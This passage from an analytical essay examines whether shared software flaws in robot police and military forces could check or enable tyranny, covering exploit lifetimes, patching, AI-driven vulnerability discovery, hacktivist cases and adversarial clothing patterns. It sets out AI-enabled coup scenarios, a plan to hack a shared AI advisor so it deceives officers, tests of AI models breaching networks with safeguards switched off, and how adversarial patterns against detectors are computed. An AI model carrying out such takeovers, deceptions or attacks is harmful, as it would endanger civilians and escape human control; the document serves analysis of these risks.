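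Everyone who adopts the new standards will also share any flaws in them. In separate research published the same week, Anthropic weakened the mathematics behind two of the standards. It said this posed no practical threat but that it was "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how its researchers had used an AI model in July to significantly weaken HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme, though the attack did not affect any system in production. A force whose machines can change algorithms quickly would cope better with such discoveries than one that relies on a single algorithm, even if that algorithm looked good when the government bought the machines.

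### One AI project behind most weapons

Davidson and colleagues describe how shared flaws could arise during weapon design. In their scenario, a government centralizes all AI development for national security. The president and a few senior officials keep the most advanced hacking abilities to themselves, while the army replaces soldiers with robots. When the legislature opposes the president's plans, the president hacks many military systems at once, disables some and uses the others to impose martial law.

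They give two reasons why someone could hack so many systems together. A group with a big lead in hacking could find separate flaws in many different systems. Alternatively, a single AI project might have designed most of the weapons, because its AI was much better at military research than its rivals', and reused software that could carry the same flaw into many of them.

Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that, although armies are already vulnerable to hacking, their machines are not yet autonomous or numerous enough for hackers to carry out a coup with them.

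Software reuse is the best-supported assumption, since Unitree built its whole range from one codebase without wartime pressure or an AI designer to speed up the work. AI might add to the problem, because coding agents tend to repeat each other's mistakes. But an exploit that works on one robot won't necessarily work on others that share its code. The official entries for UniBLEed list only the G1 EDU, even though Unitree's other robots came from the same codebase.

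It is less clear that one project would design most weapons. Davidson and colleagues expect rising costs, government centralisation and AI that speeds up its own development to reduce the number of leading projects. In the recent work on cryptography, two rival companies made such discoveries separately, which is some evidence against a monopoly. However, both have restricted access to their findings, so a few people in companies and governments now know about weaknesses that almost nobody else knows about. This is similar to the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear.

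The flaws would also have to remain unrepaired until the attack. Davidson and colleagues recommend using advanced AI to strengthen critical systems before such AI becomes widely available. Defenders could use it to find the same flaws an attacker would look for. But if the president controls the only AI good enough to find the flaws, the president can also leave them unrepaired.

An attacker who finds a flaw in most of an army's weapons still needs a connection to them, and the army can keep its units on separate networks. But the attacker may need only a small part of the force, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other units from intervening.

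An established dictator would have less use for this plan than the president in the scenario. Davidson and colleagues present hacking as a route to power when the chain of command is sound and the machines have no secret loyalties. A dictator who holds the only command account can give the order without hacking anything. Those without the account, such as a general, a minister or a foreign government, would be the ones with a reason to hack the force.

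Davidson and colleagues also describe a coup that needs no robots. Most officers in an army come to use the same AI system for strategic advice, and a small group hacks it. The group then uses the system to tell all the officers at once that the coup has broad military support and has already succeeded. Armies could come to depend this heavily on one AI system long before they replace their soldiers with robots.

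## How long a flaw stays usable

A plan to disable or capture a force needs a flaw that is still open on the day of the attack. Someone must first discover the flaw and build an exploit for it, and others may later discover it independently. If one of them tells the maker or the public (disclosure), the maker can write a patch and the owner can install it on one unit after another. An attacker who needs nearly every machine can no longer use the flaw soon after installation begins, while one who needs only a few can use it until almost every unit is patched.

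### How long exploits lasted before 2017

The best-known measurements come from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 study by Ablon and Bogart for the American research organisation RAND. It analysed 207 exploits dating from 2002 to 2016. They came from a private research group that served as a stand-in for a nation state. Such groups rarely let outsiders study their exploits.

Ablon, in a conference talk also titled *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, said that more than 70 per cent of the group's exploits had each taken no more than 31 days to build. The exploits and their flaws then stayed unknown to the public for an average of 6.9 years. A quarter of the flaws became public within about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Ablon found no characteristic that reliably predicted a long life, probably because the sample was too small, so someone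 holding a single exploit could not have known how long it would last.

Some flaws disappear without anyone disclosing them, because a programmer rewrites the code for another reason. Others are "immortal" because the maker no longer maintains the product and will never fix them. A regime's robots might have many immortal flaws if their supplier went bankrupt or came under sanctions.

Ablon warned that the results apply only to similar collections of exploits. They are also at least ten years old, so they predate the use of today's AI models to find flaws.

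### The survival formula

If an exploit has a mean life of L, the chance that it still works after a time t is:

exp(−t/L)

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The area under this curve is L, and Ablon calculated the average of 6.9 years as the area under a fitted curve. The table compares that average with two shorter ones.

| Mean life | Still works after 1 month | After 1 year | After 5 years |
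|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 years | 99% | 87% | 48% |
| 3 years | 97% | 72% | 19% |
| 6 months | 85% | 14% | about 1 in 22,000 |

The middle row is close to the average lives of 1,115 and 1,078 days that another RAND analysis reported for flaws in two kinds of IT infrastructure software. The six-month row is an illustration, not a measurement.

An exploit with a mean life of six months would be of little use to dissidents saving it for a crisis years away. It could still be useful to a foreign state that can choose when to use it.

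The formula assumes a constant rate of loss, which means an exploit that has survived for five years is as likely to survive the next month as a new one. RAND's data fit this only roughly. With L = 6.9 years, the formula predicts that 80 per cent of exploits will survive for 1.51 years, but only 75 per cent did. At 9.53 years, the predicted and actual figures are both about 25 per cent. More exploits failed early than a constant rate would suggest, perhaps because some flaws are easy for other people to find.

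A constant rate also leaves out sudden changes. If the maker replaces the robots' Bluetooth software, every exploit that relied on the old version stops working on the same day. Holding several exploits is therefore less of a safeguard if they rely on the same component. Suppose a group has five, each with a 14 per cent chance of lasting a year. The chance that at least one survives is just over 50 per cent if they fail independently, but could be close to 14 per cent if they all use the same component.

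### When someone else finds the same flaw

RAND also measured how often outsiders found the group's flaws and made them public. This happened to 0.87 per cent of the stock in a typical 90-day period, 5.7 per cent in a typical year and 40 per cent over the full 14 years. A steady loss of 5.7 per cent a year would imply a mean life of about 17 years, much longer than 6.9 years. Part of the difference may arise because the yearly figure is a median and includes flaws that the group had only just added.

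*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found a higher rate in a different kind of data, the records of more than 2,600 flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Overall, 12.7 per cent of the flaws had been reported by two separate parties. The share was 10.8 per cent for Chrome, 14 per cent for Firefox and 21.9 per cent for Android. The first version of the paper gave slightly higher figures for the two browsers because it included some duplicates that Google's own testing software created.

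The 12.7 per cent is not a yearly rate, so it does not directly contradict RAND's 5.7 per cent. Herr and colleagues also counted only flaws that somebody chose to report, in popular programs that many people search, often for a reward, while RAND studied flaws whose owners wanted to keep them secret. The firmware of a police robot that is not on public sale would have fewer outside searchers than Chrome, so rediscovery would probably be slower. If a regime bought a commercial robot such as Unitree's, more outsiders would search its firmware, but the regime would also get their bug reports for free.

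Rediscovery also tends to come in bursts. For Chrome and Android, more than 60 per cent of rediscoveries occurred in the first month after the original report. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for three years until two teams found it within a few days of each other. If people search the same code with the same new tool, their discoveries are not independent.

How long a flaw stays usable also depends on who finds it second. It closes if the maker finds it, but if another attacker finds it and keeps quiet, it stays open and two groups can use it. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that RAND measured only how often flaws became public, whereas critics of government secrecy worry about rivals who find them in secret. Herr and colleagues report that someone else had already found and used one of five serious flaws in a leak of US National Security Agency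 hacking tools, but they caution that nobody knows how representative those five were.

This hidden overlap matters to civilians because dissidents who keep a flaw secret so that they can one day stop the machines also leave it open to anyone who wants to take them over.

### From the patch to the last unit

Disclosure used to give owners a head start, because most attackers needed time to build an exploit after learning of a flaw. Google measures the average "time to exploit" from the release of a patch to the first known attack. It was 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), from Google's security company Mandiant, estimates −7 days for 2025, meaning that the first known attack came, on average, a week before the patch. The average covers only flaws that attackers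 are known to have used, and most flaws may never be exploited.

Attackers can keep using a flaw after a patch is released. In 2025 at least two groups used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software before a patch existed, and three more used it after the patches came out. These later attackers depend on the many owners who are slow to install updates. Over a year, organisations fully repaired only about 54 per cent of the flaws in routers and other devices at the edge of their networks, according to SecurityWeek's report on the 2025 edition of Verizon's annual study.

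Verizon's 2026 DBIR found that the average time to patch had grown by almost two weeks, and that software flaws had overtaken stolen passwords as attackers' most common way in, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026). *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) explains that the patching figures come from more than a billion repair records from the security company Qualys. Abbasi writes that defenders were working harder than ever and still falling behind.

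A regime might do better than these companies. It would have one kind of robot instead of thousands of products, and could order every unit to install an update overnight. But some units would miss the update because they were switched off, under repair or out of contact. The maker also has to write the patch first, and Unitree took more than four months to write most of the UniPwn fixes.

A slow rollout gives more time to attackers who need fewer machines. Suppose machines wait an average of 30 days for a patch and installations follow an exponential curve. Half of the force is still vulnerable after 21 days, and a tenth after 69 days. Dissidents who need to stop at least half of the machines have three weeks, while a plotter who can stage a coup with a tenth of them, the share that Davidson suggested might be enough, has almost ten. Patching therefore removes the possible check on the regime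 well before it removes the danger of a hijacking.

### AI that finds flaws

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model so that they could secure their own software. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model was significantly better than earlier models at simulated attacks with many steps.

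*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, separates finding flaws from building exploits. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, most of them on exploits, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. Mythos 5, released in June, was modestly better.

The evidence on discovery is less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of newly recorded serious flaws was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, so part of the rise could be due to more searching rather than a better model. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited code library that its maintainers had already scanned with other AI tools, which suggests that earlier models had already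 found most of what it could find there.

For a regime's opponents, faster discovery has two opposite effects. They can build more exploits, but the regime's engineers can find and close the same flaws sooner. Suppose a group builds r exploits a year at random times, and each lasts for L years on average. The group then has an average of r × L working exploits, and the chance that it has at least one on a given day is:

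1 − exp(−r × L)

With one new exploit every two years and a mean life of 6.9 years, that chance is 97 per cent. If the mean life falls to six months, the chance drops to 22 per cent. To return to 97 per cent, the group would have to build about seven exploits a year, 14 times as many as before. AI therefore helps the attackers on balance only if it speeds up their work by a larger factor than it shortens the life of each exploit.

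The regime has the source code, can test every new version before release and can spend more on searching for flaws, while its opponents may have only a stolen or captured robot to study. But its opponents need only one flaw, and the regime has to find nearly all of them, including any that updates introduce. It then has to install the fixes on its robots. Epoch AI concludes that if models like Mythos became widely available, owners would have to patch much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks.

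Attack data from before Mythos Preview show little of this. Kutscher does not think breaches in 2025 were the direct result of AI, and Verizon's researchers blamed the rise in exploited flaws on patching backlogs more than on AI.

### Proofs that remove whole classes of flaws

AI can also help show that certain flaws are absent. In formal verification, someone writes a precise statement about a program, such as "no input makes it crash", and a mathematical proof of it, which a separate program checks. This used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude produced such proofs for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem.

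The project started from fuzz tests, which run a program on many varied inputs to see whether any causes a crash. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude turned 239 of these tests into proofs that cover every input under 64 megabytes. The work took a few weeks, and Claude fixed some bugs along the way. Many exploits begin with an input that corrupts a program's memory, so proofs like these could close a major route into a robot's firmware.

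The proofs cover only the parts of each library that the chosen tests reach. They also assume that the program does one thing at a time on a simplified model of Linux and of RISC-V, a family of processor designs. The choice of processor is already less of a limit, since *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers a complete program for x86, the design behind most PCs and servers. But proofs for a robot that runs many programs at once on another kind of chip would take more work.

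A correct proof can also miss the important flaw. A proof that Unitree's cloud service never crashes would not have revealed its missing ownership check, since a service without that check can run without crashing. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the difficult part becomes deciding what to prove and describing the system accurately. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, adds that people later found bugs even in seL4 and CompCert, two carefully verified systems that other experts had reviewed.

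Keles also argues that correctness is harder to define in the parts of a system closest to people. A proof can show that a robot's camera software never crashes, but nobody has a formula for when a person in a crowd is a threat. Verification would therefore make a force harder to hack but do little to stop it from misjudging people, and it would not protect against a stolen signing key or a bribed official.

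### Taking the force offline

A regime could also disconnect its machines from outside networks. An attacker would then have to get an exploit onto a maintenance laptop, a memory stick or a spare part, or recruit somebody with access. In RAND's collection, 71 exploits worked remotely and 76 were local, meaning the attacker needed prior access to the machine. Ablon recommends physical isolation to defenders, but also warns them to watch removable media.

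Isolation also slows the owner's repairs, because technicians may have to carry each update to every depot. An attacker who has found a way in can then rely on an old flaw. The chance of success is roughly the chance of delivering the exploit multiplied by the chance that it still works. In an invented example, an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of reaching a connected force, but exploits there last only six months on average, so the chance of success after a year is about 12 per cent. If isolation cut the chance of delivery to 20 per cent but let exploits last 6.9 years on average, the chance of success would be 17 per cent. Isolation would usually help the owner more than this, but it can help the attacker if patching nearly stops.

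Machines used for policing are also hard to isolate completely. A commander who wants to move them around a city needs a radio link, which attackers can target. Machines left without a link for weeks would have to act on old orders, and nobody could call them back quickly. A commander could compromise by keeping the command link but cutting off the internet, the maker's cloud and Bluetooth. An exploit that arrived by memory stick would then spread only as far as the sticks or the internal network carried it.

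Stuxnet, malicious software that researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz even though the control systems there had no internet connection. It could spread on USB drives. Its makers, widely believed to be the United States and Israel, used four Windows zero-days, stolen signing certificates and detailed knowledge of the plant's equipment in an operation that few groups could pay for.

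### Why using an exploit usually spends it

An attacker who used a flaw to stop 10,000 police robots at once would probably not be able to use it again. The owner would notice immediately, and engineers could examine the machines' memory and network records, find the flaw and begin work on a patch. Until the patch was ready, they could cut off the route the attacker had used. Other governments might also obtain a copy of the exploit and repair their own robots, or use it against somebody else.

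An attacker who captures the machines can delay repairs by blocking updates and perhaps by making the machines resist anyone who comes to fix them. But the attack would still expose the flaw, and any unit the attacker missed could be patched.

A flaw stays usable longer when attackers exploit it quietly. In Mandiant's investigations, intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days overall and 122 days in espionage cases. Some spies who used a program called BRICKSTORM stayed for nearly 400 days on network devices that had little storage and no ordinary security software. Many robots may have the same limits. Stuxnet stayed hidden for a time because it showed the plant's operators normal readings while it damaged the centrifuges. It became useless for new attacks after it spread to computers outside the plant, researchers found it, and Microsoft closed the flaws it used.

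An attacker who wants to stop a whole force cannot do it discreetly, and cannot rehearse on the real fleet without risking discovery. Testing on a bought or stolen robot is safer, but that robot may have different firmware from the deployed ones. The attacker would find out whether the exploit works on the whole fleet only by using it, and has a reason to use it early, before a patch arrives.

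## Who could exploit a flaw

An attacker with a working exploit still has to reach the machines, test the exploit without alerting the owner, choose when to use it and survive the regime's reprisal. Dissidents, insiders and foreign states have different strengths at these tasks. The table roughly compares them for a robot force that a competent government protects.

| Need | Dissidents | Insiders | Foreign states |
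|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the flaw | Few skilled people, little time | Can read the source code, or already know of a flaw | Large teams and a stock of exploits |
| Reaching the system | Over the internet, or through a defector | Already inside | Remote access built up over years, and spies |
| Testing unnoticed | On a bought or stolen robot | On the maker's test machines, as part of the job | In their own laboratories |
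| Timing | Want to act during protests, but a patch may come first | Know when patches are due and where the machines are | Can fit the attack to their own military plans |
| Surviving reprisal | Exile protects the hackers, but not helpers at home | Few suspects, all within the regime's reach | Mostly safe, unless the regime retaliates |

The closest evidence comes from break-ins at police databases, railways, an airline, a prison and traffic cameras in Belarus, Russia and Iran. Some intruders only exposed information, which embarrasses a regime but leaves its system working. Others disrupted the system, which is comparable to disabling a robot force, and a few briefly controlled part of it, which is comparable to capturing one.

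### The Belarusian Cyber Partisans

The Cyber Partisans are hackers who want to topple Alexander Lukashenko's government, according to The Record's *How the Belarusian Cyber Partisans are fighting a digital war*. They began by defacing government websites in September 2020, after a disputed presidential election. At the end of that month they took over two state television websites and interrupted the live broadcast with footage of police brutality, according to a blog of the Kennan Institute, an American research centre. They controlled only what people saw on those sites.

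In July 2021 they announced a much larger break-in at the interior ministry. Bloomberg interviewed the hackers, reviewed some of the documents and reported that the hackers had copied dozens of police and ministry databases. The material included lists of alleged informants, footage from police drones and detention centres, and recordings from the government's wiretapping system. Belarusian journalists confirmed the data was authentic, according to the American think tank CEPA. The German broadcaster DW saw screenshots of a database called "Street Riots", which held details of almost 39,000 people, most of them protesters.

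The hack is confirmed to have exposed data. It may also have caused some disruption, since many of the ministry's online services were down from 8 to 16 July. The ministry blamed a heatwave, which CEPA calls untrue. The police could still use the original databases after the hackers had copied them. According to Charter97's *Operation “Heat”*, Lukashenko's only comment on the subject was to tell officials who could not protect their computers to go back to paper. A ruler who had replaced the police with robots could not fall back on paper.

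The group attacked the state railway in January 2022 and demanded that it refuse to carry Russian troops who might invade Ukraine. The railway admitted only that the attack had slowed electronic ticket sales, according to RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the US government. *Belarus's New Revolutionaries* (Gallagher, 2023) cites railway employees and social media posts that describe trains halting in several cities. *Hackers in Belarus claim to have disrupted trains* (Gallagher, 2022) reports that, after the invasion began, the hackers said they had stopped trains in Minsk, Orsha and Osipovichi by encrypting data on the devices that route them. There is therefore good evidence that the group disrupted ticket sales, but weaker evidence that it stopped trains.

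A spokeswoman also said the group could have shut down the railway's signals, which might have caused collisions, but had chosen not to. RFE/RL could not verify this. If it is true, the same break-in that delayed troop trains could have killed passengers had the hackers chosen differently.

On 28 July 2025 the Cyber Partisans and another group, Silent Crow, claimed an attack on the Russian state airline Aeroflot. The airline reported "a failure in the IT infrastructure", according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Major cyberattack on Aeroflot causes chaos at Russian airports* (2025). But Russian prosecutors confirmed a cyberattack, which forced Aeroflot to cancel more than 100 flights, according to AP News' *Cyberattack on Russian airline Aeroflot* (2025). CPO Magazine reported that the attackers had allegedly spent over a year inside the network and destroyed thousands of servers. Aeroflot said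 it had restored its schedule by the following afternoon, and experts put its losses at about $2.9 million, according to Meduza (2025). The quick recovery casts some doubt on the alleged destruction of thousands of servers, although an airline can perhaps fly with many of its systems down.

It is unclear whether any state helped. AP News calls Silent Crow Ukrainian, but Meduza says nobody knows who its members are. After the 2021 leak, a spokesman for another hacker group, the Ukrainian Cyber Alliance, told Current Time that activists had obtained the data, "not the special services". This was only his opinion. The Cyber Partisans say they mostly work alone.

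They have survived partly by staying out of reach. Their main members live outside Belarus, according to Euromaidan Press' *Belarusian cyber-guerillas have a victory plan for the revolution*. A court declared the group extremist in August 2021, which increased the penalties members and supporters face if caught (The Moscow Times' *Belarus Brands Group Who Claimed to Hack Interior Ministry 'Extremist'* (2021)). The group told New Eastern Europe (2025) that plenty of people volunteer, but few have the skills and many soon leave because the work is often monotonous and risky.

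### The Evin prison cameras

In August 2021 a group calling itself Edalat-e Ali, or Ali's Justice, released footage from security cameras in Tehran's Evin prison. Amnesty International analysed 16 clips and found evidence of beatings, sexual harassment and deliberate neglect of people who needed medical care. Governments rarely confirm embarrassing hacktivist claims as clearly as Iran's did. Iranian officials first claimed that Israel had hired actors, but later admitted that the footage was real (DW's *Videos confirm systemic abuse in Iran's jails* (2021)). The head of the prison system accepted responsibility and apologised (DW's *Iran* (2021)).

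The hackers also disrupted the prison's surveillance. Arab News' *Leaked footage shows grim conditions in Iran’s Evin prison* (2021) describes a video they released in which the control room monitors go dark one by one and then show the word "Cyberattack" while guards film the screens on their phones. The Record's *Hacktivists leak videos of abuse in Iran Evin prison* reports that, according to the hackers, this had happened months earlier, and that the Iranian government had kept quiet about it. It is unclear who the hackers were or whether a state helped them.

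Their access was limited. Former prisoners told RFE/RL that the cameras covered the public wards but not the section run by the intelligence services. The guards lost their view of the prison for a time but still controlled it. The exposure did little for the prisoners at first. The Center for Human Rights in Iran's *Hacked Iranian Prison Footage Provides Limited Glimpse of Right of Abuses* said that the prisons chief had yet to keep a promise to prevent further mistreatment.

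### Foreign access to Tehran's cameras

On 28 February 2026 an Israeli air strike killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Israel had been monitoring nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras for years and that the cameras sent encrypted images to servers in Israel, according to The News (2026). One camera showed where the bodyguards and drivers of senior officials liked to park. According to The JC, Israel also interfered with parts of several phone towers near Khamenei's compound so that his guards' phones seemed busy when anyone called to warn them.

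A senior Israeli defence official confirmed the role of the cameras in a report carried by Michigan Public (2026), but this official was also anonymous and on the attacking side. The American general Dan Caine, speaking on the record, said only that space and cyber operations had disrupted Iran's communications and sensors. If the reports are right, Israel spied through a whole city's cameras for years and briefly disrupted a few phone towers. This is much deeper access than the hacktivists are known to have had, but it didn't involve taking over an armed force.

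Even an intelligence service with this much access wanted human help. Berman reports in *Israel hacked Tehran traffic cameras to track Khamenei ahead of assassination* that the CIA had a human source on Khamenei. Uren (2026) explains in *The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran* that the advantage also faded quickly once the bombing started, because the cameras were useful for learning people's routines and the bombs disrupted those routines. After about four hours, the Iranian government shut down the country's internet. Uren suggests that a very effective cyber campaign may limit itself by pushing the victim to such drastic measures. A regime under attack might likewise cut its robots off from outside networks, so a foreign state would want to do most of its work in the first few hours.

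### What insiders have that outsiders lack

An outsider has to work out which firmware the machines run, which accounts can give them orders and when the next patch is due. Some insiders know all of this and can test an exploit on the maker's own robots, where a crash looks like ordinary development work. An insider who holds the signing key can sign malicious firmware that the machines will accept, without needing a flaw.

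In Belarus, insiders were available because the government relied on human police. An officer, Azarau, said he had overheard commanders give illegal orders to attack and arrest peaceful protesters in August 2020. He left the force, fled to Poland and joined ByPol, a group of former police and security officers. Gallagher's *Hacktivists wage cyberwar on Putin's supply lines* recounts that none of them were hackers, but they soon began working with the Cyber Partisans. *Meet the hackers* (The Economist, 2023) reports that ByPol claimed 600 members by 2023.

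A regime with an automated force would have far fewer people in a position to defect, but each of them could do more damage. Suppose it replaces 10,000 police officers with robots, that only five engineers can sign an update, and that everyone has a 1 per cent chance of turning against the regime in a given year. The human force would lose about 100 officers a year, which it could replace. For the robots, the chance that at least one of the five engineers turns is:

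1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9 per cent

About once in 20 years, someone who can disable or capture every machine turns against the regime. If two engineers must sign each update, the chance that at least two of the engineers turn in the same year is only about 0.1 per cent.

These numbers are invented, and they rest on two assumptions that may be wrong. The first is that engineers decide independently, when a massacre could turn several of them against the regime at once. That would strengthen the argument that shared flaws check tyranny, because the risk to the regime would rise with its cruelty. The second is the 1 per cent figure, which is probably too high for people whom the ruler has chosen for their loyalty, pays well and watches closely, and who would each be one of five suspects if anyone acted. An engineer who signs software also never receives an order to attack a crowd, and so may never face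 the choice that made Azarau leave.

Insiders can also be the people civilians have most reason to fear. Forethought is concerned that a chief executive could plant secret loyalties in AI systems. Such an executive would have the same advantages as a sympathetic engineer, and probably more money and protection.

### Whether AI closes the gap

The Cyber Partisans lack people with the skill and patience for dull work, and AI can now do much of that work. On 1 December 2026, the British AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated network. Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive research. Unlike the institute's earlier tests, it had no planted way in.

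*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, without human help, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute that ran the test had not seen models do in its tests before.

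The conditions were favourable to the attacker in several ways, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out:

- The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally limit the models' help with hacking.
- The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching for intruders or responding to them.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended, so they started roughly where an attacker with a foothold would, though without a login.

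The institute nevertheless calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models can probably do more than the test required.

For the comparison of attackers, the result is strong evidence that AI can cheaply find a way through a well-designed network. It is weaker evidence that AI can reach the network in the first place, and it does not show whether a model could test an exploit unnoticed. People would still have to decide when to attack and deal with the risk of reprisal. A robot force also has unusual hardware, but there is some evidence on that. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested models on real software and hardware and found that GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top "Elite" category. In November, Geller's *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply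 than humans could* (2026) reported a similar advantage for AI in connected devices, a category that includes robots.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers combine hacking software written for security testers with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. The agency said that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of the attacks it had seen. The tools are also "noisy", which makes them easy to detect, although future ones may be stealthier. Detection matters less to a criminal who tries thousands of companies than to dissidents, who have one target and might lose their only way in.

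The regime can use AI as well. China's army already uses it to detect intrusions, according to an analysis of procurement documents that Uren cites. For now, attackers may gain more. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that the NCSC's Dave Chismon argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Chismon expects this imbalance in the short term because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. If a regime let an AI system defend its robots without human approval, it would also give that system power over the whole force.

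Dissidents would find it hard to get access to the best AI models. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a test of attempts to get round its cyber safeguards, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company sets stricter limits for accounts it considers higher risk and reserves a more permissive version of GPT-6.2 Astra for vetted security users. Dissidents who hide their identity would struggle to pass the vetting, and a request to break into police robots looks much the same whether it comes from a democrat or a criminal. Dissidents could use open models instead, but so could the regime. A foreign state with its own AI developers has better options than either the dissidents or the regime.

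*How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that models like Claude Mythos reduce the number of people a group needs to cause serious disruption. The post describes a possible coup in which a small group gets early access to such a model, finds weaknesses in important infrastructure, strikes during a political crisis, and then uses existing political or security connections to claim authority. According to the post, Mythos makes the access, the search for weaknesses and the timing more plausible. The model does not provide the connections, which a general or minister is more likely to have than a hacker in exile.

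The post also raises a concern about who decides on access. Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing, so plotters might try to pressure or infiltrate the company. One reader replied that the first AI-enabled takeovers might happen in "rogue countries". Another suggested that states with weak institutions, concentrated digital infrastructure and poor control over their armies would be most at risk. These are guesses, but a regime that ran its whole police force through one system would have concentrated digital infrastructure.

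### What an intruder might want

The argument that shared flaws are a check on tyranny depends on whoever breaks in wanting to stop the machines. This is a reasonable assumption about the Cyber Partisans, who oppose the government and say they avoided endangering train passengers. But a rival within the regime who wants to rule the country needs a working force, and would rather capture the robots than disable them.

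A foreign state's interests may match the population's for only a few hours, or not at all. Tehran's traffic cameras also helped the Iranian government identify and track protesters, according to The Week (2026). If the Financial Times' sources are right, Israel had access to nearly all of them for years, and it had a reason to keep them working because it could watch through them. An intelligence service that had hacked into a robot force might likewise watch through the robots' cameras while the robots went on arresting people, and disable the robots only when its own government went to war.

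Shortly after the bombing of Iran began, a popular Iranian prayer app sent users a message urging soldiers to lay down their weapons or join "the forces of liberation". Nobody knows whether any did, but each soldier could choose to. Robots would not respond to such an appeal unless their makers had built them to, so a foreign state that wanted them to change sides would have to take control of them. Dissidents who had accepted that state's help to break into the robots' systems would then have to trust it to give up control of every police robot in the country.

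## Clothing and patterns that defeat machine vision

An adversarial pattern is a printed or worn design computed to make a vision model miss or misread a person. Unlike a software exploit, it doesn't require a route into the regime's computers, because a robot has to process whatever is in front of its camera. Every machine that runs the same model shares the weakness, and anyone can exploit it by wearing a coat with the pattern on it.

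### How researchers compute a pattern

A person detector is a model that draws boxes around the people in a picture and gives each box a confidence score between 0 and 1. The machine discards boxes that score below a threshold, which most of the studies in this section set between 0.5 and 0.7. A pattern can therefore hide its wearer by pushing the score of the wearer's box below the threshold, without making the wearer look like something else.

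Researchers usually start with a pattern of random colours and a detector whose weights they have. They paste the pattern onto many pictures of people, run the detector and calculate how each small change of colour would alter its scores. They then change the colours to lower the scores, and repeat. Engineers train models in the same way, except that they adjust the weights instead of the pattern.

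A pattern that works only in the original image file is useless on a street. At each step, researchers therefore rotate, resize and brighten the pattern at random, and they favour smooth shapes and colours that a printer can reproduce. In short, they look for the pattern p that minimises

average over x and t of s(x, t(p))

where x is a picture of a person, t is a random change of angle, size or light, and s is the detector's score for that person. Newer studies put the pattern on a three-dimensional model of a clothed body, so that they can optimise it for every viewing angle.

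Dissidents may not have the weights of the regime's detector, but they could design a pattern against public detectors and hope that it also works on the regime's. How well an attack made against one model works on another is called transferability. Optimising the pattern against several detectors at once usually improves transferability, because a pattern that exploits the quirks of only one model would fail on the others.

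Another method is to query a detector repeatedly and watch its scores, without access to its weights. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* to suppress the main object in 77.5 per cent of images for one detector (median 1,079 queries) and 59.1 per cent for another (median 290). But they computed a new patch for each image, and their printed trial used objects, not people. The method also requires reading the detector's scores, which someone with a stolen robot might be able to do but a protester in the street could not.

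### How to read the success figures

Precision is the share of a detector's boxes that contain a person, and recall is the share of people it finds. Lowering the confidence threshold raises recall but usually reduces precision. Average precision summarises this trade-off across all thresholds in one number from 0 to 100 per cent, and a strong attack produces a low figure. Mean average precision averages this figure over several kinds of object.

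Attack success rate is easier to interpret. It is the share of people, usually counted frame by frame, for whom the detector draws no confident box in roughly the right place. It should be compared with the miss rate for people in ordinary clothes, because detectors miss some of them too.

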